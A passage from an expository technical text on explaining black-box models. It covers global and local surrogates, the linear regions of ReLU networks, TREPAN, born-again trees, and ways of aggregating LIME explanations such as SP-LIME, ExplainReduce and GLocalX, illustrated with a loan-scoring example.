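Inside a box, the best linear surrogate again misses only the term 3·u·v for each pair, where u and v are the distances from the centre. In a box of half-width r, this error is at most 3r² per pair. With r² = 0.1, it is at most 0.3. Each box then covers a tenth of the square for each pair, so covering every combination of features takes about 10^(d/2) boxes. (Boxes with these sides don't quite fit the square, but cutting one feature's range in two and the other's in five gives exactly ten boxes with the same maximum error.)

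Fewer boxes mean larger errors. With n equal boxes per pair, the missing term has a variance of 1/n², and the pair has a total variance of 5/3. The ratio of the two stays the same when they are summed across pairs, so the fidelity of the whole patchwork is R² = 1 − 0.6/n² for any number of features.

| Boxes per pair | Largest error per pair | R² | Boxes, d = 2 | Boxes, d = 10 | Boxes, d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
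| 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 2 | 32 | 34 million |
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 3 | 243 | 8.5 × 10^11 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.994 | 10 | 100,000 | 10^25 |

The top row shows the single global surrogate. With ten features and the modest fidelity standard, 32 linear formulas would be enough, and a patient analyst could read them all. At the higher standard, a thousand explanations, each from a different box, would cover 1 percent of applicants. With 50 features, no achievable number of explanations would cover a noticeable share of applicants, even though each explanation is accurate where it applies.

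However, this count applies only if the analyst does not know how F is built. Someone who knows that F is a sum over pairs can describe each pair separately. The same ten boxes per pair then come to 250 boxes for 50 features instead of 10^25, with exactly the same errors. The formula itself needs three coefficients per pair, or 75 in all, and has no error. The number of features is the same in each case, so dimension alone cannot be the obstacle. The patchwork needs so many boxes because it treats every combination of conditions in different pairs as a new case, even though the pairs do not affect one another.

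For this function, the bank could even discover the pairs by experiment. It picks one applicant, raises two features by an amount h, first separately and then together, and calculates

F(both raised) − F(one raised) − F(other raised) + F(neither raised)

The result is 3h² if the two features are partners and zero if they are not. Testing all 1,225 pairs among 50 features takes 1,276 queries. But a result of zero shows only that the two features do not interact for this applicant and this h. They might interact for other applicants, or only in the presence of a third feature, and there are 19,600 possible triples. The experiment needs few queries because the bank has already guessed what structure to look for, and the bank would still have to check the resulting formula across the whole population.

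### The linear regions of neural networks

Many neural networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is exactly linear in its inputs as long as no unit switches on or off. The network therefore divides the input space into flat-sided regions, and a linear explanation is exact inside each one. Describing the whole network exactly in this way takes one linear formula per region.

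A network with N units has at most 2^N linear regions, because each unit is either on or off. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, illustrate exponential growth in the number of regions with an older construction, a network of 3n + 4 units whose output is a sawtooth with 2^n teeth. When they added a little random noise to its weights, most of the teeth disappeared. They took this as a sign that networks come close to the maximum only when someone sets their weights very carefully.

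Networks can have far fewer linear regions than their architecture allows. The earliest exact counts for trained networks, by Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), covered networks with only 22 hidden units, but later counts covered larger ones. For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, a formula by Pascanu and colleagues, given in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), guarantees that some choice of weights gives at least 16 × 16 × 529 = 135,424 regions. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained networks of this shape to memorise random labels and counted every region inside the square from −1 to 1, finding about 1,151 before training and between 41 and 4,341 during it. For networks with four layers of 128 units, Dhayalkar (2025), in *The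 Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph*, estimated about 7,000 regions, against a theoretical upper bound of 4.4 × 10^15.

A small number of regions does not always help someone seeking an explanation. When Qi and colleagues gave networks 10,000 random labels to learn, the count fell to 41 and the networks failed to form a useful decision boundary. With 500 labels, the count rose well above its starting value.

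Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, explain why typical counts are so much lower than the maximum. For a network with random weights and d inputs, they proved that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most about

(constant × number of units)^d / d!

This bound does not depend on depth, provided that the network's slopes and biases are well behaved. The reasoning is that a unit adds many regions only if its input crosses the switching point many times, which requires very steep slopes or careful coordination. For the network with 96 units and two inputs, the predicted count was 96²/2 = 4,608 regions over the whole plane. The networks tested started near that figure and stayed within a small factor of it during training.

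But the number of inputs is the exponent. With ten inputs, the same 96 units would give about 10^13 regions by this estimate. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted the regions of small trained networks with more inputs, and their results show how quickly the numbers grow:

| Trained network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 32, random labels (Qi and colleagues) | 2 | 96 | 41 to 4,341 |
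| Four layers of 16 (Gaines and Bi) | 4 | 64 | 624,000 |
| Four layers of 16 (Gaines and Bi) | 5 | 64 | 5.0 million |
| Californian house prices (Gaines and Bi) | 8 | 128 | over 8 million, search stopped |

Even when a network has far fewer exact local explanations than the theoretical maximum, it still has far too many for anyone to read. This is already true of a network with five inputs, and practical networks have many more.

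The regions are also small around a typical input. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest border was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units in the network. With 192 units, that is less than 0.01. A straight line through the input space crossed about as many regions as the network had units. Any neighbourhood wide enough to contain other realistic inputs, including the one set by LIME's kernel width, will normally span many regions, so a linear surrogate fitted there averages over them.

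A short and nearly accurate description may still be possible. A region count treats neighbouring regions as separate even when their slopes barely differ or they give the same decision. A network that closely imitated the running function would need many flat pieces to follow the curved term 3·x1·x2, yet a formula with three terms would describe it almost perfectly. Neighbouring regions also have much in common, since crossing a border normally switches a single unit. The five million regions that Gaines and Bi counted all come from about a thousand weights, which describe the network completely and compactly, though not in a form a person can follow. Whether a readable description exists depends on how much the slopes vary from region to region and whether the variation follows a pattern. A region count measures neither, so the only way to find out is to fit a candidate and measure its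 fidelity over the whole distribution.

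## Fitting one simple model to the whole black box

A global surrogate is a single readable model meant to approximate the whole black box. To build one, the bank runs the black box f on inputs that represent all its applicants and fits a simple model g to the outputs. The simple model may be a decision tree, a linear formula or a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. The bank then measures the fidelity of g to f on inputs it did not use for fitting, since a large enough tree could match the original outputs by memorising them.

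Testing the surrogate takes as little effort as testing a fit to a single local region. With 1,000 held-out applicants, an observed agreement of 92 percent is accurate to within about 1.7 points at 95 percent confidence. But a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants will have only about ten members in that sample. The surrogate could disagree with f on every member of the group and still agree on 99 percent of applicants overall, so a bank that cares about a small group has to test the surrogate on that group separately.

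### TREPAN

TREPAN, the algorithm Craven and Shavlik used in 1995 to extract trees from neural networks, is an early example of this procedure. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm divides its training examples at every split, so few are left for choosing the lower splits. Anyone with access to f can label as many invented inputs as they like, so TREPAN generates more examples and labels them with the network. For example, if a node receives only applicants with an income below 30,000 and a debt ratio above 0.4, TREPAN generates random applicants who meet both conditions, labels them, and chooses the next split from at least 1,000 real and invented examples combined.

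The sampling procedure draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. The invented applicants can therefore combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 19 and thirty years with the same employer. The set of all combinations that can be drawn this way, possible and impossible, is the extended support of the data. A tree fitted partly to the extended support may use some of its few splits to imitate the network on combinations that no real applicant will ever have.

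The user limits the size of the tree, so it matters which node TREPAN expands first. It picks the node with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node with a reach of 30 percent and a fidelity of 90 percent scores 0.03, while one with a reach of 5 percent and a fidelity of 60 percent scores 0.02. TREPAN expands the first, although the tree already fits better there. That is sensible if the aim is high overall fidelity, but it leaves small groups until last.

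TREPAN's splits can also test several conditions at once. An "m-of-n" split is satisfied when at least m of its n conditions hold, for instance at least two of "income above 40,000", "no missed payments" and "age over 30". Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 splits per tree and compared the results with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows trees directly from the data:

| Task | Agreement with network | Agreement if errors were unrelated | Splits, TREPAN | Splits, C4.5 |
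|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 72% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 81% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 87% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 84% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree, even if neither imitates the other. The third column estimates this agreement from the accuracies of the network and the tree, by adding the chance that both are right to the chance that both are wrong. All four trees agree with the network more often than this estimate, so they reproduce some of its mistakes as well as its successes. The margin is 22 points for heart disease but only five or six for the two DNA tasks, so the raw fidelity figures for those two overstate how closely the trees imitate the network.

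Counting splits makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because an m-of-n split contains several conditions and takes longer to read. When Craven and Shavlik counted every condition, TREPAN's promoter tree had 23.8 and C4.5's had 11.2. Only TREPAN's protein-coding tree was clearly shorter than C4.5's (36 against 155). TREPAN's trees were still more accurate on all four tasks, with 81.8 percent against 71.0 percent for heart disease, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The networks had at most 40 hidden units, which is tiny by later standards.

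### Size, fidelity and coverage

The running function, f = x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2, shows how much fidelity a slightly larger surrogate can gain, and how much depends on its form. All of these surrogates cover the whole square:

| Surrogate | R² | Agreement on sign |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0.40 | 79% |
| Tree with three splits and one score for each quarter of the square | 0.64 | 87% |
| One split at x1 = 0 and a linear formula on each side | 0.85 | 84% |
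| Approve if both features are above −0.18 | – | 92% |
| The same, but also approve if both are below −0.58 | – | 96% |
| x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2 | 1 | 100% |

The fourth and fifth surrogates are trees with two and four splits. They have no R² because they return only a decision. Both predict the bank's decisions better than the linear formulas in the third row, which track the score more closely. A surrogate designed to match scores uses its flexibility on applicants far from the decision boundary, where an error in the score does not change the decision. So the bank should decide whether it wants to predict scores or decisions before choosing the form of g.

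A surrogate that has to stay small can also be made more faithful by covering fewer inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues propose that the user fix two of size, fidelity and coverage and study the third. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on a toy dataset in which one class of points surrounds the other, then fitted decision trees to the network inside circles of decreasing radius. With no limit on size, the trees had good fidelity at every radius and became simpler as the circle shrank. In another experiment, they fitted logistic regressions to a classifier of diabetes data and gradually relaxed a penalty on the number of features. At smaller radii, the surrogates were generally more accurate for a given penalty, and the sparsest ones needed fewer features.

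They also refitted a surrogate 500 times at each radius, using a fresh sample of 200 points each time. The fits varied slightly more between runs when the circle was larger. These are small demonstrations, each built around a chosen input, but the results are what one would expect of a smooth model.

However, fitting the surrogate to a smaller region doesn't always raise R². If the bank refits the linear surrogate to the quarter of the square where both features are negative, the typical error falls from 1 to 0.25, but R² stays at 0.40.

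### Exact surrogates

All the trees so far are approximations, except the last formula in the table. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish such "empirical" surrogates, which must match the model only on a finite set of inputs, from "faithful" surrogates, which must match it everywhere. The best-known faithful surrogate is the born-again tree, which Vidal and Schiffer introduced in 2020. Their algorithm takes a random forest or another ensemble of decision trees and finds the smallest single tree that gives the same class as the ensemble for every possible input.

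This is feasible because an ensemble of trees has a finite structure. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, and together the thresholds cut the input space into a grid of cells. The ensemble's answer is constant within each cell. For any box B made up of cells, the number of leaves in the smallest exact tree is therefore

leaves(B) = 1, if every cell in B has the same class

leaves(B) = the smallest value of leaves(left part) + leaves(right part) over all possible splits, otherwise

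The algorithm stores the answer for each box so that it never solves the same box twice, and it uses bounds to skip splits that cannot be the best. Even so, the grid grows quickly. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion cells.

For many practical datasets the search finishes, and the single tree is typically simpler than the ensemble. But the smallest exact tree can be enormous. Suppose a committee of 21 one-split trees decides by majority vote, and each tree votes on a different yes-or-no feature. A single tree that imitates the committee can stop only when 11 votes agree, which can happen in 705,432 ways, and each way needs its own leaf. For a committee of n trees, with n odd, the number of leaves is the number of ways to choose (n + 1)/2 items from n + 1, which is 6 for three trees and 924 for eleven. If the features are independent coin flips, the best tree that checks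 only five of them for each applicant agrees with the 21-tree committee 67 percent of the time.

Yet the committee is easy to understand, because one m-of-n split, "at least 11 of these 21", reproduces it exactly. The tree is huge because each of its splits can test only one feature.

Checking that a surrogate is exact is a separate difficulty. It is easy for two single trees, because the classes only have to match wherever a leaf's box in one tree overlaps a leaf's box in the other. Two trees with 100 leaves each need 10,000 comparisons. An ensemble's answer depends on one leaf from every tree, so 50 trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8^50, or about 10^45, combinations. No input can reach most of these, because their conditions contradict each other, but a single consistent combination may be enough to change the vote. Vidal and Schiffer proved that deciding whether one tree is equivalent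 to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Vidal and Ferry stress that hardness results of this kind do not rule out solving many practical cases.

The bank in the running example could not use born-again trees, because building them requires the model's internal thresholds, which the supplier keeps secret. Exact compilation is therefore not model-agnostic. When features are continuous and the model can only be queried, no finite number of queries can prove that a surrogate agrees with the model on every input.

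An exact match on every possible input may also be unnecessary, since some inputs are implausible, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of service. Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring an exact match only in plausible regions, such as those that contain data. Related methods shrink an ensemble while preserving its decisions. Emine and colleagues (2025) repeatedly search for an input on which the smaller ensemble and the original differ, add it as a constraint and solve again, until no such input remains. Yajima and Matsui (2026) limit the guarantee to a region that holds a chosen fraction of the data. Both methods still produce an ensemble, which may be too large to read.

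### Twelve ways to summarise a random forest

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest recent evidence on ordinary data. It compares 12 methods for turning a forest of 500 trees into something readable, using 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public datasets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with classes. Nine of the methods learn only from the forest's predictions, while the other three also use its trees. To keep the surrogates comparably small, Mairhöfer and colleagues generally required each leaf to hold at least a tenth of the training data.

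For numerical outcomes, SLIM matched the forest most closely on 23 of the 28 datasets. SLIM is a tree with a linear formula in each leaf, like the third surrogate in the table for the running function. A single linear formula was among the best three methods on 14 of the datasets, but it beat SLIM on only three. For classes, inTrees had the best average rank. It selects a short list of rules from the paths through the forest's trees. Two kinds of ordinary decision tree, fitted to the forest's predictions, ranked next.

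In the simulations with numerical outcomes, the surrogates differed greatly in size:

| Surrogate | Splits, conditions or coefficients | Match to the forest's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| New tree built to resemble the forest's trees (ART) | 3 to 4 | Generally poor |
| Tree with linear formulas in its leaves (SLIM) | Under 10, not counting the formulas | Best where effects were wave-shaped |
| One linear formula | Up to 77 | Among the best where effects were linear |
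| Weighted set of overlapping rules (node harvest) | Up to 103 | Good in nearly all simulations |
| The forest's most typical tree (MRT) | Up to 671 | Generally poor |

The largest surrogate in the table is thus one of the least faithful. A single tree from a forest poorly summarizes the average of 500 trees, however many splits it has. The paper gives a minimum node size of a tenth of the data for the forest too, which is hard to reconcile with single trees this large. SLIM also ranks better than it should, because the count omits its coefficients. With 20 features, a SLIM tree with four splits can have 105 coefficients.

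Most of these results are ranks, so a surrogate can come first out of twelve and still approximate the forest poorly. The methods were also not all compared on the same datasets. Six could handle only numerical outcomes, and node harvest produced results on just 13 of its 28 eligible datasets. ART and RuleFit each exceeded a 24-hour limit in every run on two datasets.

Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether each surrogate used the same variables as the forest, which often ranked the surrogates differently than comparing their predictions with the forest's. In one simulation, only eight of 100 variables affected the outcome. The forest's most typical tree came closest to the forest's use of variables, although it matched the forest's predictions worst. It split on all 92 irrelevant variables, while node harvest used none of them and typically seven of the eight relevant ones. Because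 forests do split on irrelevant variables, the typical tree described the forest more literally, even though node harvest gave a cleaner account of the data.

When features are correlated, a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using the wrong variables. If rent rises and falls with income, a surrogate that uses rent can imitate a model that uses income on nearly all real applicants. But an applicant who relied on the surrogate and moved to a more expensive flat would not change their score from the model. High fidelity on the data shows that the surrogate can predict the model's output for similar applicants, but not which inputs the model responds to.

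### The linearity score

Eshbaugh turns the fidelity of a global surrogate into a measurement of the black box itself. The linearity score of a network f is

λ(f) = R² of the best linear surrogate for f

For the running function it is 0.40, and for the network that predicted medical insurance costs it is 0.92.

Even a surrogate this faithful can miss what the network gained over an ordinary linear regression, which was 0.09 in R² (0.87 against 0.78). The surrogate left 8 percent of the variance in the network's predictions unexplained, so nearly all of that gain could lie in the part it missed. If the variance of the network's predictions is 87 percent of that of the real costs, as it would be for a well-calibrated model, a linear surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 could have an R² against the real costs of anything from 0.61 to 0.78, depending on how its differences from the network correlate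 with the network's errors.

Those departures can even make the surrogate more accurate than the network. On Californian house prices, the linear surrogate was about equally faithful to the network in the middle of the income range and in the top tenth. In the middle, its RMSE against real prices was 0.72, compared with the network's 0.52. In the top tenth, the surrogate predicted better, with an RMSE of 0.84 compared with the network's 0.93. This is a drawback for an auditor, because the surrogate partly hides the network's failure on high incomes.

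A network can have a low linearity score without being complicated. Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve x·sin(x), for x between −4 and 4, and got a linearity score of −0.01. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. But a tree with two splits, at −3.25 and 3.25, reaches an R² of 0.70 on the same curve, and an additive model, which can give each feature its own curve, could fit it perfectly.

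### Whether a simple surrogate must be unfaithful

Simple models often cannot approximate complex ones well, but sometimes they can. The four-split tree above gets 96 percent of the running function's decisions right, and ten-odd splits were enough for 86 to 96 percent agreement with Craven and Shavlik's networks. An ensemble with thousands of splits may compute something very close to a straight line, which a person can write down. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, first say that such approximation is often impossible, but then overstate the point by writing that using a simple surrogate "necessarily results in low fidelity to the original model".

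For other functions, a particular kind of surrogate is useless. Consider a model with 20 yes-or-no features that approves an applicant when an odd number of them are "yes". Changing any one feature reverses the decision. If all combinations are equally common, a tree that leaves at least one feature unchecked on every path is therefore right exactly half the time, and a linear surrogate has an R² of zero. The rule takes only one sentence to state, so these surrogates fail because of their form, as with the committee of 21.

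For some functions, no short surrogate works well. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million different applicants, and a model could approve or refuse them in any pattern. There are far more such patterns than short descriptions, so for almost all patterns, a surrogate that agrees with the model on 90 percent of applicants takes at least about 550,000 bits to specify, or roughly half a bit per applicant. But almost all of these patterns look like random noise, and a model trained on real data usually has far more structure.

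Whether a given black box has a simple and faithful surrogate is an empirical question, and a surrogate can meet one criterion without the other. Liu and Yang's surrogates for stroke models, for example, were very faithful but too long to count as simple. A bank that finds a small, faithful surrogate knows that its model has one, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, because a different kind of surrogate might have succeeded.

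Blanc and colleagues show how to use a surrogate tree that is too large to build. A tree with 30 levels can have a billion leaves, but the path for any one applicant passes through at most 30 splits. Their algorithm queries f to work out only the splits on that path, and returns the features it used as the explanation. It can also produce the top few layers of the tree, which give a partial view of the whole model. The guarantees assume yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely, and they hold for most inputs. Within those limits, explanations for different applicants are consistent with one another because they are all paths through the same global surrogate. LIME does not guarantee this consistency, because it fits a new surrogate for every applicant.

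## Combining many LIME explanations into a global summary

LIME can explain every prediction in a dataset, but thousands of explanations are too many to read. A bank that wants to understand the whole model could use a program to select a few explanations to read, average their coefficients into one score per feature, or merge them into a single model that predicts f's output. Only the merged model is a global surrogate, and the bank can measure its fidelity over all applicants.

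### Choosing explanations with SP-LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced SP-LIME (for "submodular pick") alongside LIME itself. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. SP-LIME runs LIME on every input in a dataset and puts the results in a matrix W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the absolute value of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of input i, or zero if that explanation leaves the feature out. For text, the importance of feature j is

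I_j = √(W_1j + W_2j + … + W_nj)

The square root narrows the differences, so a feature with 100 times the total weight of another is only ten times as important. The coverage of a set V of explanations is then

c(V) = sum of I_j over every feature j with a non-zero weight in at least one explanation in V

SP-LIME looks for the set of B explanations with the highest coverage. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so it builds one greedily, at each step adding the explanation that raises coverage most. Each feature counts only once, so an explanation adds less coverage as the set grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the highest possible coverage.

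Suppose that LIME returns these coefficients for four loan applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Debt ratio | Age | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −4 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total absolute weight | 9 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Importance I | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The explanation for A covers income and debt ratio, so its coverage is 3 + 4 = 7. B also scores 7, C scores 6 and D scores 3. If SP-LIME breaks the tie by picking A, adding B would gain nothing, C would gain 2 for age, and D would gain 3 for age and years in job. With a budget of two, the bank therefore reads the explanations for A and D, which together reach the maximum coverage of 10.

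The bank never sees B's explanation, in which a higher income lowers the score. This explanation contradicts A's on both features and may be the most informative one in the table. SP-LIME counts it as redundant because W omits the signs of the weights and coverage depends only on which features appear.

The same thing happens with the running function, f = x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2. Nearly every local explanation has a non-zero slope on both features, so any one of them has full coverage. A bank that read only the explanation at (0.5, 0.5) would see a slope of 2.5 on each feature. No second explanation could raise the coverage, even though both slopes are negative at (−0.5, −0.5).

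### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulation with product reviews to test whether SP-LIME helps people judge a model. They added ten artificial features that were related to the correct answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests until they had two with almost the same validation accuracy but test accuracies at least 5 percent apart. A simulated user read B explanations for each forest, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with SP-LIME than with the alternatives. The advantage over randomly chosen LIME explanations was large when the user read only a few.

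This task suits SP-LIME's coverage function well. The simulated user recognises an artificial feature immediately and only has to find out that the forest uses it, so the sign of its effect and the inputs it affects matter little.

The second test used the classifier of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and a version trained after many words that would not generalise had been removed. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3 percent against 69.0). In each setting, 100 crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw six explanations of up to six words each and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at this whichever method supplied the explanations, and considerably better when SP-LIME selected the explanations than when the selection was random.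 In a further experiment, workers improved the original classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. They deleted 200 words on average with SP-LIME and 157 with random selection, and the classifiers edited with SP-LIME ended up more accurate on the web pages.

The best-known test involved a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained badly. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to answer "wolf" whenever it saw snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same ten with LIME explanations:

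| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group of students who looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The result also supports LIME's explanations more than it supports SP-LIME, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose the ten photographs themselves.

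None of these experiments measured whether the selected explanations predict f on other inputs. A student who had noticed the snow could probably have predicted many of the classifier's answers to new photographs, but nobody tested this.

### Averaging the coefficients

Averaging the local explanations uses all of them, including B's. For the running function, the local slope on x1 is 1 + 3·x2, which varies evenly between −2 and 4 across applicants. Its mean is 1, as is the mean slope on x2. The averaged formula is therefore x1 + x2, the global linear fit with an R² of 0.40. The bank could have obtained this formula from a single regression.

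Positive and negative slopes partly cancel in this average, so many summaries average absolute values instead. A third of applicants have a negative slope on x1, with an average size of 1, and two-thirds have a positive slope, with an average of 2. The mean absolute slope is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. This figure shows the typical size of the effect but not where it is positive or negative. It is also not useful as a coefficient, since the formula 5/3·x1 + 5/3·x2 has an R² of only 0.22.

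Neither average distinguishes f from x1 + x2 − 3·x1·x2, whose interaction has the opposite sign. Both functions have mean slopes of 1 and mean absolute slopes of 5/3, but they make opposite decisions on 41 percent of applicants.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) call such averages "makeshift" global attributions in *Summarize with Caution* and note that many common tools offer them. The SHAP version, mean absolute SHAP, is now more familiar than the LIME one.

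Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) provide the only direct test of SP-LIME's importance score covered here, in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. They suspected that the score favours common words because it is the square root of a word's absolute weights summed over all documents. For example, a word with a weight of 0.01 in 1,000 documents scores √10 ≈ 3.2, while a word with a weight of 0.5 in ten documents scores √5 ≈ 2.2. They proposed two alternatives. One is the mean absolute weight over the documents where LIME gives the word a non-zero weight, which is 0.01 for the first word and 0.5 for the second. The other multiplies SP-LIME's score by a factor between 0 and 1 that is high when a word's weights are concentrated in one class and low when they are spread across many.

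To compare the scores, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each test document in order of global importance and recorded the fall in the probability of the class that the model had originally predicted. Their measure averages this fall over the first K deletions:

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × sum, for k from 0 to K, of the average fall after deleting k words

A good ranking should produce a steep fall as the first words are deleted. The experiment used two neural networks. One classified 3,000 review sentences as positive or negative with 85 percent accuracy, and the other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 75 percent accuracy. Up to 20 words were deleted from each sentence and up to 50 from each post.

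Deleting words by SP-LIME's importance score did only slightly better than deleting them at random, and no better over the first few deletions. Both alternatives produced much steeper falls. The plain average was slightly ahead on the reviews. The score that favours words specific to one class was ahead on the newsgroups, probably because a word that matters greatly for one topic and little for the other 19 has a low average. All three scores used the same LIME explanations, so the weakness was in how SP-LIME combined them. *NormLime* (2019) also averages only over explanations that use a feature, and it gives more weight to those in which the feature has a larger share of the total.

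The result is stronger evidence against the importance score than against the explanations SP-LIME selects, because SP-LIME uses the score only to decide which features are worth covering. In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) object more broadly that combined LIME importances are "just a set of numbers" and cannot replace the black box.

### Assigning inputs to local models

A set of local models can predict f only with a rule for which model applies to which input. Suppose the bank keeps four local explanations of the running function, one from the centre of each quarter of the square. The one at (0.5, 0.5) is 2.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 − 0.75, and the one at (0.5, −0.5) is −0.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 + 0.75. The fidelity of the set depends on how the bank uses it:

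| Score given to each applicant | R² over the whole square |
|---|---|
| From the formula for the applicant's own quarter | 0.96 |
| The average of all four formulas | 0.40 |
| From one of the four formulas, chosen at random | −0.84 |

The bank can also blend the formulas gradually. Suppose it uses the local formulas at the four corners of the square instead, and weights them by (1 ± x1)/2 × (1 ± x2)/2, so that each corner's formula counts for more as the applicant gets closer to that corner. The blend then equals f exactly. None of the four formulas contains the term x1·x2, so the interaction is entirely in the weights, and a person who read only the formulas would miss it. The assignment rule is therefore part of the explanation and has to be readable too.

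Yao and colleagues describe hybrids of this kind, which combine several local models using "soft" weights. They recommend reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit and marking regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) chooses local models by how well they predict f on other inputs, which SP-LIME does not consider. It generates about 500 local explanations, calculates each one's error on every input in the dataset, and greedily selects a few. One version maximises the share of inputs for which at least one selected model is accurate to within a set tolerance. Greedy selection is again guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage, but coverage here means inputs predicted accurately instead of features mentioned.

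On most of the twelve datasets tested, about five local models did as well on test data as all 500. Many of the local explanations are therefore redundant, but five may still not imitate the black box closely, because the full set may also imitate it poorly.

ExplainReduce's weak point is how it assigns a local model to each input. For inputs in the original dataset, it picks the selected model whose output is closest to f's, so f's output must already be known. A new input gets the model assigned to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. Seppäläinen and colleagues concede that this has "obvious limitations", although they found that it worked reasonably well. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the local models fitted the original inputs better than a single global linear model did, but on test inputs the global model was more faithful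 than even the full set of local ones. Part of this reversal is probably due to test inputs that were poorly fitted by their nearest neighbour's model.

Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, give each local model a radius and leave inputs outside every radius unexplained. Their method selects at most K local models to cover as many inputs as possible, provided that each model agrees with the black box on a minimum share of the inputs within its radius. They tested it on a random forest that sorts people into four patterns of Parkinson's disease or none. With the minimum set at 90 percent, the selected models reached about 90 percent fidelity but covered only 40 to 50 percent of the data. Two global decision trees covered all of the data with about 70 percent fidelity.

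The two fidelity figures refer to different patients. The local models match the forest for roughly 36 to 45 percent of all patients and offer nothing for the rest, while the trees match it for about 70 percent. The trees might score above 70 percent on the patients the local models cover, because those patients could be easier cases. On the simpler task of predicting whether someone has Parkinson's at all, the local models did not beat the trees.

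Both papers also tested SP-LIME's selections as predictors, which the 2016 experiments had not done. SP-LIME covered fewer inputs at every budget in Li and colleagues' tests, and it never outperformed ExplainReduce in the tests by Seppäläinen and colleagues.

### Merging local rules

Rules are easier to merge than linear formulas because each rule includes the conditions under which it applies. GLocalX, Setzu and colleagues' method, starts from rules produced by LORE, which explains a prediction by fitting a small decision tree around the input and reading off the branch the input follows. GLocalX then repeatedly merges the two sets of rules that cover the most similar inputs. Where two rules give the same answer, it widens them into one. For example, "refuse office clerks aged 50 or over" and "refuse anyone aged 40 or over" become "refuse anyone aged 40 or over". Where two rules conflict,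 it keeps the more faithful one and narrows the other to reduce the overlap. It accepts a merge only if this improves a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules, and at the end it discards the least faithful rules.

If several of the resulting rules apply to an input, GLocalX uses the one with the highest accuracy. If none applies, it gives the majority answer.

Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with decision trees fitted directly to the black box's outputs and with the full collection of local rules. For random forests, the fidelities were as follows, with the number of rules in brackets:

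| Dataset | GLocalX | Tree of depth four | Full tree | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) | 0.959 (926) | 0.876 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.906 (452) | 0.658 |
| Diva (tax fraud) | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.853 (976) | 0.794 |
| German (credit) | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.830 (76) | 0.766 |

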